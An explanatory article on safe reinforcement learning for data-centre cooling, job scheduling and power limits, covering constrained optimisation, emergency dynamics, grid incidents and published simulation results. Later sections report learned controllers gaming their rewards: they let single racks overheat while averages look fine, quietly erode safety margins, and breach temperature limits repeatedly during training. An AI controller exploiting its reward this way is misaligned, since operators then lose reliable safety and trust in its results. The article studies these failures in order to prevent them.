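# Safe reinforcement learning for data-centre workload and energy management

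## Data-centre control and reinforcement learning

A data centre is a building that houses servers, storage devices and network equipment, along with the electrical and cooling systems that keep them running. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which decisions bring the most reward over time. Such a program can choose a data centre's cooling settings, job schedules and power limits, often reducing energy use compared with fixed rules. But trial and error is risky with equipment that can overheat. Safe reinforcement learning is usually defined as learning to maximise expected reward while respecting safety constraints during training, during use, or both, a definition that *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces to 2015.

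Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025), cooling accounts for about 7% of electricity use at efficient hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the big technology companies, and over 30% at less efficient enterprise data centres, which organisations run for themselves. Servers account for around 60% on average. A controller that reduces only cooling energy therefore has little left to save at the most efficient sites, where job scheduling and server power matter more.

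### From the grid connection to the server

Electricity usually arrives from the utility at about 12 kilovolts or more. It then passes through switchgear to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which stores energy, for example in batteries, and powers the equipment when the grid fails (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024, *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*). The UPS only has to last until the backup generators take over. A flywheel can supply power for up to a few minutes and batteries for 15 minutes or more, according to the air-conditioning trade publication ACHR News. Once utility power is stable again, it recharges the UPS.

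Power distribution units then lower the voltage, usually from 480 volts to 400 or 208 in the US, and divide the supply among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Power supplies in the servers or racks convert the alternating current into the direct current that chips need.

Each power conversion loses some energy. A modern UPS of the common double-conversion type is at least 95% efficient, and the best server power supplies reach 92%. If one kilowatt-hour (kWh) enters such a UPS, about 0.95 kWh comes out and roughly 0.87 kWh reaches the chips, memory and fans, not counting losses in transformers and cables. The other 0.13 kWh becomes heat inside the building.

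IT power is the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment draw. In a conventional data centre it changes fairly slowly. In AI data centres, according to the IEA, it repeatedly swings by more than half the rated server load within a second, and batteries are becoming critical for managing these swings.

### From the server to the outdoor air

Nearly all IT power turns into heat, which the cooling plant has to move outdoors as fast as it appears. In an air-cooled hall, the racks stand in rows, with cold aisles in front and hot aisles behind. Server fans draw air from the cold aisle and blow it into the hot aisle, 6 °C to more than 22 °C warmer.

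*Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes three cycles that then carry the heat out of a typical site with chilled water. Room cooling units draw in the hot air, pass it over coils of chilled water and return it to the cold aisle. Pumps carry the warmed water to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, which cools it again. The chiller transfers the heat to a separate water loop, which carries it to a cooling tower to be released outdoors. Many smaller sites instead cool the air directly with refrigerant. In mild weather, an economiser can use outside air or water from the tower for some or all of the cooling, so the compressors slow down or stop.

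Air cannot carry enough heat away from the densest racks. Van Geet and Sickinger report that some supercomputing racks drew 60 kilowatts in 2013 and that some recent ones draw more than 125. Operators cool such racks with liquid, by fixing cold plates with internal channels to the chips or by submerging the electronics in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. A cooling distribution unit keeps the liquid at the right temperature and pressure and transfers the heat to the building's water loop. Many of these designs still rely on room air to remove part of the heat, so operators have to control air and liquid cooling at once.

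The temperature limits come mostly from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. It recommends 18 to 27 °C for air entering the equipment, and allows a wider range of 15 to 32 °C for equipment in its class A1. Operators should aim for the recommended range to keep equipment reliable, while the allowable range covers only the conditions in which manufacturers have tested that the equipment works.

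Engineers measure the overhead of this plant with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total annual energy divided by the annual energy of its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no energy went to cooling, lighting or conversion losses. Van Geet and Sickinger cite a 2022 survey average of 1.55 for large data centres, and a few very efficient sites get below 1.1. PUE alone is a poor target for a controller, because the fans inside the servers count as IT equipment. Warmer supply air makes those fans spin faster, which raises IT energy, so the ratio can improve while the site uses more electricity.

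### What a controller can set

A cooling controller can change the supply-air temperature, fan speed, chilled-water temperature and pump flow. A scheduler decides which server runs a job and when, which affects where and when heat appears. A power cap enforces an upper limit on the power of a server, rack, row or site, slowing the equipment down to stay within an electrical limit. If the site has batteries, a controller can also choose when to recharge them, which draws power that the site may need elsewhere.

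Most of these quantities already have some automatic control. A setpoint is a target value, such as a supply-air temperature, that lower-level equipment is meant to maintain. This equipment usually uses a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adjusts a valve or fan according to the present error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, reviewed heating and cooling in ordinary buildings and found that PID control dominates at this lower level because it is simple, robust and cheap. Schedules and rules at a higher level choose the setpoints.

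Van Geet and Sickinger advise data-centre operators to measure the air temperature at the equipment intakes and raise the supply temperature in small steps until the warmest intake is close to 27 °C. They suggest a practical setpoint of about 25 to 26 °C, which leaves some room for error. In halls with a raised floor, fan speed should be adjusted to keep the air pressure under the floor constant. They also advise letting the chilled water run warmer when the load is low. Demand response is an agreed cut in electricity use when the grid operator or utility asks for it. Their examples are modest: dimming a third of the lights, switching off idle office equipment or running on backup generators.

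A data centre's conventional controller is the rule-based or feedback controller that its operators already trust. A learned controller can replace it, tune it or supervise it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues stress that each role requires a different degree of authority over the equipment. When a learned controller only chooses setpoints, the existing PID loops still carry them out, as in the well-known case of Google's cooling controller.

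A learned controller's control period is the time between two of its decisions. For cooling, this is typically 5 to 15 minutes, and Wang and colleagues use 15. PID loops keep correcting the plant between decisions. The timing of scheduling decisions depends more on when jobs arrive and finish than on a fixed interval. With a 15-minute control period, a load that rises by 50% within a second could cause damage for up to 15 minutes before the cooling controller's next decision, so electrical protection has to act sooner.

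### Why fixed rules fall short

The safe setting that uses the least energy depends on several machines at once. Raising the supply-air temperature reduces the chiller's load but speeds up the server fans. Van Geet and Sickinger describe a server whose fans run 30% faster when the intake air warms from 25 to 33 °C. Fan power grows with the cube of fan speed, so it more than doubles (1.3³ ≈ 2.2). Outdoor weather changes how much heat the chiller and tower can remove, and the workload changes how much they need to remove. Cooling units also interfere with one another. If each has its own humidity control, one can add moisture to the air while its neighbour removes it.

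Van Geet and Sickinger expect that raising the hall temperature usually saves more power on cooling than it adds in fan power. Wang and colleagues found a possible exception in simulation. They trained a controller for 50 simulated days on one hall with Singapore's weather, then tested it for a simulated year. It used 20% to 25% less total power than the simulator's built-in controller, which adjusts only the supply temperature. The trained controller supplied colder air and less of it, the server fans slowed, and IT power fell by more than 20%. Under this control, a higher hall temperature no longer brought clear savings.

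Those percentages call for caution because they rest on a simulated fan response and a simple daily workload pattern, and they compare a controller that could vary two quantities with one that could vary only one. At a site where cooling takes 7% of the electricity, better cooling alone could not save nearly as much. The experiment is better evidence that the best setting differs between sites, which is reason enough for an operator to want a controller that can find that setting from data.

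### A cooling decision as a learning problem

Wang and colleagues' hall illustrates the terms reinforcement learning uses to describe a decision. The state is what the controller can observe when it decides: the temperature at each sensor in the hall, the cooling power, the IT power and the outdoor temperature. The action is a supply-air temperature and an airflow for each cooling unit. After each control period, the controller receives a reward, a number that here rises when the hall stays near a target temperature and falls as the site draws more power. A penalty lowers the reward further when the temperature leaves a chosen band. The policy is the rule that maps the state to an action, here a neural network. The standard notation for state, action, reward and policy, also used in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), is s, a, r and π.

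Some simple physics links the action to the next state. If the air in the hall mixes well and the temperature has settled by the end of the control period, then

hall temperature = supply temperature + k × IT power ÷ airflow,

where k is a constant for the hall. Suppose that the supply air is at 20 °C and the hall settles at 28 °C, a rise of 8 °C. Cutting the airflow by a third raises the hall to 32 °C. By the cube law it also cuts fan power by about 70%, which looks like an excellent bargain to anything that counts only energy. If IT power then grows by 10%, the hall reaches 33.2 °C.

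A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of such a problem. It assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on earlier history. The aim is to find the policy that maximises the expected sum of future rewards,

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning algorithm in Wang and colleagues' experiment trains two neural networks together. One is the policy. The other estimates the long-term reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

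Those estimates improve only if the controller explores, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. Learning this way takes a great deal of experience. Wang and colleagues cite a learned controller for building air conditioning that needed 500,000 interactions to settle on a policy. At one decision every 15 minutes, that would take more than 14 years. Some of the trials would also be bad, and on a live site a bad trial can lead to an emergency.

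### Adding limits to the problem

The reward described above mixes energy and temperature in a single number, so somebody has to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree of overheating is worth. A constrained Markov decision process keeps them apart. It has a reward to maximise and one or more separate costs, each with its own limit:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ εᵢ for every cost i.

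R is the reward, Cᵢ is a cost such as the number of degrees above a temperature limit, and εᵢ is the maximum total cost the operator will accept. The policy should maximise expected reward while keeping each expected cost within its limit εᵢ.

Su and colleagues also use the term for problems with stricter limits, and they separate limits on actions from limits on states. Limits on actions are easy to enforce because a designer can restrict the controller's range, for example to supply air temperatures between 18 and 27 °C. Limits on states are much harder to enforce because the state depends on how the plant responds. A permitted supply temperature can still let the hall overheat if the airflow is too low or the servers are too busy.

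### Three strengths of guarantee

Claims that a learned controller is safe can mean quite different things. For example, one requirement is that the temperature in the hall must not exceed 32 °C. Wang and colleagues apply this limit to the air in the hall's hot zone, which is stricter than ASHRAE's limit on the air entering the equipment. A violation is a control period in which the temperature exceeds the limit.

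The weakest guarantee is that the controller meets the limit **on average**. For example, it might limit violations to 1% of control periods in expectation. A year has 35,040 periods of 15 minutes, so this permits about 350 violations, which could all occur consecutively in one heatwave and last more than three and a half days. Counting violations also treats 33 °C and 45 °C alike, although a designer can correct that by counting degrees above the limit instead. The average also covers many possible years, so a data centre could spend one year in a hundred entirely above 32 °C and still meet the guarantee if the other 99 had no violations.

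A controller can instead meet the limit **with a stated probability**, for example a 99% chance that a whole day passes without a violation. This would still allow violations on three or four days a year, and it does not limit how hot the hall gets on those days. The strength of the guarantee also depends on the length of time it covers. If the 99% applied to each control period separately, and violations in different periods were independent, the chance of a full day of 96 periods without a violation would be only 38%.

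The strongest guarantee is that the temperature stays at or below 32 °C at every step of every run, so cooler periods cannot offset a breach. This guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, such as how accurate the model of the hall is and how quickly IT power can rise. Su and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy its constraints in theory and still break them on real equipment, because simulations differ from the plant and loads are uncertain. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a step, since a controller that checks the temperature only at the end of each 15-minute period can miss a peak in between.

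Some methods offer none of the three. They discourage violations, usually by penalising them during training, but do not rule them out. Su and colleagues describe limits handled this way as soft constraints, and limits that must always hold as hard constraints.

The guarantee a site needs depends on the limit. Su and colleagues note that most limits in power systems must hold at every instant, but that limits on the average can suit storage and load scheduling, where a brief deviation may do no harm. A data centre could reasonably apply ASHRAE's recommended limit of 27 °C to the average temperature and its allowable limit of 32 °C to every time step. The site should also check whether the guarantee covers training or only the finished policy, since a policy that now keeps temperatures within 32 °C may have exceeded that limit many times during training.

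## How a bad control decision becomes a power or thermal emergency

A short violation of a temperature limit may do no harm. How long it lasts depends on how fast the hall is warming and how soon something corrects the bad control decision. In a thermal emergency, equipment is close to temperatures that force it to slow down or shut off. In a power emergency, a site's demand exceeds what its electrical equipment or supply contract allows. In a grid emergency, the grid operator is short of supply and may order customers to cut demand. One emergency can cause another, because overheating increases the power needed for cooling and losing power stops the cooling.

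### How fast a hall warms

A hall warms when its equipment produces more heat than the cooling plant removes:

warming rate = (heat produced − heat removed) ÷ heat capacity.

A hall's heat capacity is the energy it takes to warm the hall and its contents by one degree. Suppose the cooling stops while the servers keep drawing 1 MW, in a hall with a heat capacity of 100 megajoules per °C. One megawatt is one megajoule per second, so the hall warms by 0.01 °C a second, or 0.6 °C a minute. If the air entering the servers starts at 27 °C, the top of ASHRAE's recommended range, it passes the allowable limit of 32 °C after a little more than eight minutes. By the end of a 15-minute control period, it reaches 36 °C.

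Most of those 100 MJ go into racks, servers, floors and walls, because air stores very little heat. In *Optimal Energy and IT Service Emergency Schedule for Internet Data Center*, Zhao, Fan and Han model a data centre during a power shortage and count only the heat stored in the air. They calculate each zone's heat capacity by multiplying its floor area and height by the density and specific heat of air. By that formula, a 1,000-square-metre hall with a 4-metre ceiling stores about 4.8 MJ per degree. The same megawatt would then warm it by about 12 °C a minute, and the intake air would pass 32 °C in less than half a minute.

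A real hall initially warms at closer to the faster rate, because the heat reaches the air first, then warms more slowly as metal and concrete begin to absorb heat. If a policy is trained in a simulated hall with too much heat capacity, it learns to react over minutes when it would have only seconds in the real one. Zhao and colleagues' model also uses one-hour time steps, which are short enough for planning which jobs to run but far too coarse to show a hall overheating.

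A complete loss of cooling is the extreme case. A badly chosen setpoint more often leaves a small surplus of heat. If the plant removes 900 kW of the 1 MW, the hall with a heat capacity of 100 MJ per °C warms by 0.06 °C a minute and takes about 83 minutes to get from 27 to 32 °C. A policy with a 15-minute control period makes five more decisions in that time. It could use them to correct the error, but it may repeat the error instead, since the temperature rises by less than a degree between decisions.

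Hotter air also makes the servers produce more heat, because their fans speed up. Suppose the fans described earlier account for 50 kW of a hall's 1 MW at 25 °C. At 33 °C they draw about 110 kW, and the extra 60 kW ends up as heat in the hall. If the surplus was 100 kW at the start, it is now 160 kW, and the hall is warming 60% faster.

This feedback is weak while the cooling works normally. At a fixed supply temperature and airflow, cooling units remove more heat as the air returning to them gets hotter. In a hall where 1 MW warms the air by 10 °C, each further degree lets them remove another 100 kW, while the fans add only 7 or 8 kW. But once the chiller reaches its maximum output, it cannot remove the extra heat, and each further degree adds to the surplus heat. Eventually the servers' firmware slows the processors and then switches the machines off, which stops the warming but causes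 an outage.

### When a site exceeds its power limit

Operators often connect more servers than the electrical supply could feed at full load, a practice called oversubscription, because the servers rarely all peak together. For example, ten racks that can each draw 10 kW might share a circuit rated for 80 kW. At an average of 7 kW per rack, the total is 70 kW, which is within the rating. If a scheduler fills all ten racks at once, perhaps so it can switch off another row and save energy, demand rises to 100 kW, 25% above the rating.

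A circuit breaker disconnects a circuit that carries too much current, and it opens sooner when the overload is larger. It may carry a 25% overload for several minutes, but it opens within a fraction of a second on a short circuit. A scheduling overload usually leaves some time for correction, though possibly less than one control period. If the breaker opens, the ten racks it supplies lose that feed. Many racks have a second feed, which then takes over the whole load. The second feed also trips if the operator has let both feeds run at well over half their rating.

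Operators can first bring demand down by capping power, which slows the servers, or by using batteries to supply part of the load. As a last resort, they can shed load by switching off less important jobs or whole racks, which leaves a backlog of work. These options are more limited in colocation data centres, where tenants own the servers. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) reports that such sites account for more than half of the energy that US data centres use, and that their operators have little or no control over the tenants' computing.

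Ren and colleagues also supply the figures for a larger example, in which hot weather alone overloads a site. The site has a 100 MW limit and 93 MW of IT power. Outdoor air cools its liquid-cooled servers, and the hourly PUE is 1.05 when that air is at or below 35 °C. Above 35 °C, the site also needs refrigeration, and the PUE rises to 1.18. Ren and colleagues consider 1.18 optimistic for many real sites and cite a peak of 1.35 that Google reported for a highly optimised system in Central Europe. The site's battery stores 25 MWh, enough to bridge a power failure until the generators start.

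| Hourly PUE | Site demand | Excess over 100 MW | How long 25 MWh covers the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 97.7 MW | none | not needed |
| 1.18 | 109.7 MW | 9.7 MW | about 2.6 hours |
| 1.35 | 125.6 MW | 25.6 MW | about 59 minutes |

The servers do the same work in every row. Ren and colleagues reproduce simulated PUE figures for Virginia and Texas in which high-PUE periods often last 5 to 12 hours a day over several hot months, so the battery would run out well before the evening. At a PUE of 1.05 the site has only about 2.35 MW to spare, so recharging 25 MWh would take more than ten hours, even without losses.

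A bigger battery does not necessarily solve this. Five hours at a PUE of 1.18 drain 48.7 MWh from the battery, which can recharge only about 45 MWh in the other 19 hours. A 200 MWh battery would therefore lose a little charge every day of a long heatwave. Emptying the battery also removes the site's protection against a grid failure. A full 25 MWh battery can carry the whole 109.7 MW load for just under 14 minutes. The operator could instead cut IT power by about 9%, to 84.7 MW, and stay within the limit without the battery.

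### The ComputeAmp study

Ren and colleagues propose a framework called ComputeAmp, which plans cooling, battery use and computing together. In every time step, typically 15 minutes or an hour, it requires that

IT power + cooling power + battery power ≤ site limit,

where battery power is positive when charging and negative when discharging. Within that limit, it minimises a weighted sum of water use, battery use and lost computing performance. Water comes in because evaporating it cools the outdoor air before that air reaches the coolers, which reduces the need for refrigeration.

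A simulation of a site in Austin, Texas, covered July to September 2023. IT power averaged 84.5 MW and peaked at 98.6 MW. The simulation tested site limits of 100, 105 and 110 MW, with batteries of 25 and 200 MWh. The controller could use water and batteries but could not slow the servers. Using more water meant draining the battery less. At the 100 MW limit, water alone could be insufficient, because even at a PUE of 1.05 the site would need 103.5 MW at peak IT load. The 25 MWh battery could not always cover the excess alone either, so the site needed both.

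Ren and colleagues describe these results as directional, since the simulation assumes ideal evaporation and simplified cooling. The formulation also relies on future weather and workloads, which a real operator has to forecast, and they warn that forecast errors can push the site over its limit. They suggest reinforcement learning as one way to keep improving the cooling and workload models during operation, but list safety constraints, limited exploration and staying within the power limit at all times as unsolved problems for deployment.

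### Notice times in a grid emergency

The grid can run short of power even when a site is well within its own limit. North American grid operators declare energy emergency alerts at three levels. At level 1, all available generation is in use or committed. At level 2, the operator calls on demand response and other ways of managing load. At level 3, it is disconnecting customers or about to do so.

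The time a site has to respond depends on the programme it has joined. *POWERSLIDER* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes programmes that give between ten minutes' and a day's notice. Commercial and industrial customers commonly commit to cutting 5% to 20% of their load for two to four hours. One programme at the Californian utility PG&E gives 15 to 30 minutes' notice of each event, with at most ten events a month, each lasting up to six hours. Its customers must agree to reduce their load to at least 15% below their peak demand. In Texas, up to 450 MW of flexible computing load already follows instructions that change every five minutes.

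Ten minutes' notice can be too short for a policy that acts every 15 minutes. If the request arrives one minute after a decision, the next decision comes four minutes after the deadline. The site therefore needs either a separate mechanism that responds at once or a policy that can act between its regular decisions.

Demand response also limits a site's power draw at every instant, as Li and colleagues stress, so saving energy later does not make up for exceeding the limit. If the operator tells a site to stay below 80 MW for two hours, drawing 90 MW in the first hour and 70 MW in the second breaks the agreement, even though the average is exactly 80 MW. A policy may also have used up the site's means of complying before the request arrives. An empty battery cannot supply the servers, and a hall already at 32 °C leaves no room to turn down the cooling.

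Some of these cuts may become compulsory. According to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026), the board of PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, decided in July 2026 to propose a mandatory registry of large customers whose power supply PJM may reduce when the grid is under stress. PJM also plans to pay these customers to use less power.

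The timing of demand can matter as much as the total. In *Evaluating Grid Resilience in the Era of Ever-Increasing Data Centers*, Du, Ardiles-Cruze and Mohammadi (2026) simulated a small test grid with one large data centre over nine hours. For three 15-minute intervals, they cut the capacity of key generators by 90% and that of key lines by 95%. They then raised the data centre's demand by 20% during the disruption and lowered it at other times, keeping its total energy use the same. The energy the grid failed to deliver rose by 34.4%, from 22.9 to 30.8 MWh. They deliberately placed the data centre at an exposed point, so the percentage does not carry over to other grids. But a policy that moves jobs or battery charging to another hour could do the same damage if the grid is disrupted during that hour.

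### When many sites disconnect together

A sudden loss of load is also dangerous because it leaves more generation than the grid needs, which raises the grid's frequency and the voltage on lightly loaded lines. *Incident Review*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, analyses one such event. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre load.

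The sites' own protection had disconnected them. Many used a rule that counts voltage dips and typically transfers the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at that moment. It stayed off for hours because this rule requires someone to reconnect the site by hand. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, slightly above the normal 60, and settled after about four minutes.

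A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM reports that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup generation, which raised the grid voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by nearly 3,800 MW, the largest loss of this kind in its history. PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within its normal limit in nine minutes, and reliability was not significantly affected. Six days before the event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write binding standards for such loads. Rules on how large a voltage disturbance these loads must tolerate should follow in 2027.

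In both events, each site's protection worked as its owner had set it to. The problem was that many sites responded to the same signal in the same way. Learned policies could do this too, for example if many operators bought them from one supplier or trained them on the same electricity prices. A policy's training data would come from the data centre's event log, and Power Magazine points out that the log does not show the rise in grid frequency and voltage as a problem.

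Reconnection carries a similar risk. If ten sites each cut 20 MW during a demand-response event and all return when it ends, the grid has to supply another 200 MW at once, and more if they also start recharging batteries and cooling warm halls. *Risk-Averse Power System Resilience Planning Under AI Data Center Demand Growth* (Magableh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which demand fell from about 450 MW to 40 MW within seconds, stayed low for several hours and then recovered rapidly. NERC recommends that grid operators agree with large customers on how quickly those customers may restore their load.

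### Power swings during AI training

The rapid power swings mentioned earlier arise during AI training, when thousands of processors compute at the same time and then pause together to exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, traces synchronised power swings in production systems to this alternation, as Du and colleagues report. Malik, in *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, describes swings within milliseconds and damage to batteries, generators and cooling systems. One executive, whose company is developing equipment to manage such fluctuations, told her that a 1-gigawatt facility may draw 1.5 gigawatts for a split second.

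If a site's demand swings up and down once every two seconds, it completes 450 swings between the actions of a policy that acts every 15 minutes, and 150 if the policy acts every five minutes. Averages also hide the peaks. If demand alternates between 60 and 110 MW, the average is 85 MW, which looks safe under a 100 MW limit. A policy that receives only the average may add 10 MW of work and raise the peaks to 120 MW.

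Such swings hardly change the hall's temperature. An extra 0.5 MW for one second warms even the air-only hall described above by about 0.1 °C, so the cooling can wait for the next decision. Batteries, capacitors and power limits on the processors have to absorb the swings, because the electrical equipment can't wait that long. ComputeAmp assumes that short-duration storage or separate grid balancing handles variations within a time step, and Du and colleagues leave them out of their 15-minute model. A slow policy can still help by keeping the battery partly charged and leaving enough room below the limit for the peaks.

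### Cooling failures at CME, AWS and elsewhere

On the evening of 27 November 2025, a cooling problem at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges (Doherty, Almeida et al., 2025). The interruption lasted more than ten hours (Insurance Journal, 2025). According to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. This overloaded the cooling system, which shows that a data hall can overheat even when it is very cold outside.

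There was time to act, because the data centre's owner, CyrusOne, first told clients about the problem at 4:19 a.m., some 16 hours before CME's announcement. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), however, puts the start of the trouble about 12 hours before the outage. Insurance Journal reports that CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because the information it had suggested the outage would be brief. The same misjudgement could delay the decision to take control away from a failing policy.

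Overheating also disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, in May 2026. The Stack reports that AWS first announced the problem at 5:25 p.m. Pacific time on 7 May. AWS described a "thermal event" at a data centre in northern Virginia in which hardware lost power. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was disrupted for roughly seven hours, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. AWS restored the cooling about 20 hours after its first announcement, according to Zerotech Blog's *Amazon reveals the cause of the May 2026 AWS outage* (2026). In August 2026, storm damage at a data centre in Phoenix took the web host Namecheap offline, and the full repair took about 15 hours, according to TechRadar's *'We failed you today'*.

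An older AWS failure, which the company dates to 23 August 2019 in Tokyo, involved control more directly. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Tech Monitor, a bug in the cooling-control software's logic caused excessive communication with the cooling equipment while the software was moving from one host computer to another. The software was conventional, with no learned policy, and it failed during a routine that should have made it more reliable.

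None of these accounts attributes an outage to a learned controller. They show the consequences of an emergency but not how likely a learned policy is to cause one. The lack of such attributions is also weak evidence that learned controllers are safe. ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* describes a public register of 93 data-centre incidents between 2010 and 2026, and for 53 of them the published reports did not identify the failed equipment. Such reports are unlikely to identify what kind of program was controlling it.

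### How a learned policy could start an emergency

Exploration is the most direct cause, because a poor choice stays in force until the next decision. If one in a thousand of the building controller's 500,000 interactions were dangerous, there would be 500 dangerous trials. These could include cutting the airflow too far, filling every rack on a shared circuit or recharging the battery during a grid emergency.

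A trained policy can make similar mistakes when the weather or the workload differs from its training data. In the ComputeAmp example, cooling demand jumps when the outdoor temperature passes 35 °C. A policy trained only on milder days has no data on this jump and may schedule work that puts the site 10 MW over its limit. In June 2026, record heat coincided with the failure of the chillers at a British hospital's data centre, as ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026) reports. New servers can have the same effect, since they change how much heat a given job produces and how quickly power rises.

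Faulty sensors can mislead even a policy that has learned its task perfectly. If a temperature sensor reads 3 °C too low, a hall that appears to be at 27 °C is at 30 °C. A sensor stuck at 25 °C is worse, because the policy can keep reducing the cooling without the reading changing. A power meter that reads 2% low understates a 98 MW load by about 2 MW, which is most of the spare capacity in the ComputeAmp example, even on a mild day.

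The reward may also omit an important limit. A policy rewarded for energy savings and average hall temperature can let one rack overheat while the average stays acceptable. If the reward includes electricity cost but not the site's power limit, the cheapest hour becomes the best time to run every postponed job and charge the battery. Effects on the grid are especially easy to omit because they occur outside the site. Unless the designer limits how fast demand may change, the policy gains nothing by restoring load gradually.

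The hardest problem to notice is a policy that saves energy by using up the safety margin. It may run for months without a violation while keeping the intake air at 27 °C instead of 25 °C, the battery nearly empty and a spare chiller switched off. Suppose the running chiller fails and the spare needs ten minutes to start. In the hall that warms by 0.6 °C a minute, air that began at 25 °C reaches 31 °C before cooling returns, which is within the allowable limit, but air that began at 27 °C reaches 33 °C, which is above it. Handing control to a conventional controller when the chiller fails would not restore the lost two degrees of margin.

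## Penalising unsafe behaviour during training

A designer can discourage unsafe actions by subtracting reward for them during training. This technique, called reward shaping, needs no model of the data hall and no change to the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues name four earlier learned controllers for data-centre cooling that relied on it, and they used it in their own first experiment. Its weakness is that the policy learns from a penalty only after taking the unsafe action.

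### The cooling reward, term by term

For a hall with one air temperature and a target of 21 °C, the reward that Wang and colleagues used in each control period is

reward = exp(−0.5 × (T − 21)²) − 0.00001 × P − 0.1 × D.

T is the hall temperature, P is the site's total power, and D is how many degrees T lies outside a band from 19.5 to 22.5 °C. The first term equals 1 at the target and shrinks towards 0 as the hall gets hotter or colder. The table below assumes that P is in watts, which fits the range of rewards in the study, and that the site draws a constant 130 kW.

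| Hall temperature | Nearness to target | Power | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 1.00 | −1.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 23 °C | 0.14 | −1.30 | −0.05 | −1.21 |
| 32 °C | 0.00 | −1.30 | −0.95 | −2.25 |
| 33 °C | 0.00 | −1.30 | −1.05 | −2.35 |
| 47 °C | 0.00 | −1.30 | −2.45 | −3.75 |

Exceeding the 32 °C safety limit by one degree lowers the reward by 0.1, the same as warming from 31 to 32 °C or drawing another 10 kW. Even when a hall is already far too hot, the policy therefore gains reward by letting it warm another degree whenever that cuts power draw by more than 10 kW.

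The nearness term is worth up to 1, equivalent to 100 kW, so it strongly rewards a policy that has learned to hold the target temperature for staying there. But the term falls to about 0.01 just three degrees from the target. In a hall at 40 °C, it gives no indication of whether to raise or lower the temperature, and only the penalty favours cooling.

The trained policy depends heavily on the weights. When Wang and colleagues set the weight of the nearness term to zero, the policy used less power but let the temperature vary widely. A designer could make the penalty much larger, or add a jump at 32 °C, but too large a penalty for overheating may lead the policy to waste energy by overcooling. Le, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control*, warn that fixed weights can produce a policy that minimises only energy or only violations,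 and that good weights are hard to choose and depend on the temperature limit.

### What happened while the policy learned

The power savings of 20% to 25% reported earlier come from a simulated test year, after the policy had finished its 50 days of learning. Wang and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, modelled the hall and its chilled-water cooling in EnergyPlus, a program that simulates temperatures and energy use in buildings. The servers ran at 50% of capacity from midnight to 6 a.m., 75% until 8 a.m., 100% until 6 p.m. and 80% until midnight.

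The group trained several policies for each target temperature from 20 to 24 °C. In the test year, the saving was largest at 21 °C, and the policies kept the hall close to its target. The penalty appears to have worked, judging by that year alone.

During the 50 days of learning, however, the number of violations of the 32 °C limit rose to more than 1,000 in some settings, with the sharpest increases in the first ten days. Fifty days contain 4,800 control periods of 15 minutes, so in those settings the hall was too hot in more than a fifth of them, or for over 250 hours in total. Some violations were more than 15 °C above the limit even with the target at 21 °C, so the simulated hall passed 47 °C. Real servers would probably have slowed down or switched off well before that.

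The problem persisted with a more realistic workload. In a later simulation, Wang and colleagues used demand recorded at a data centre with 4,000 servers. Reward shaping cut average power by 28%, from 110.7 to 79.5 kW, but produced 3,446 temperature violations, half of them by about 4.5 °C or more.

These results come from one simulator and one learning algorithm, so the counts could differ on another site. They still show that energy savings and safe temperatures in a test year are a poor guide to what happened during learning. The same group later designed a safety layer, Safari, that changes unsafe actions before the plant carries them out.

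### Why a lower target did not help

A target of 21 °C is 11 °C below the limit. That margin is generous for a conventional controller, which measures the gap between the hall's temperature and its target and increases the cooling when the hall is too warm. It gives less protection when a policy is still learning, because the target then appears only in the reward and has no direct effect on the plant.

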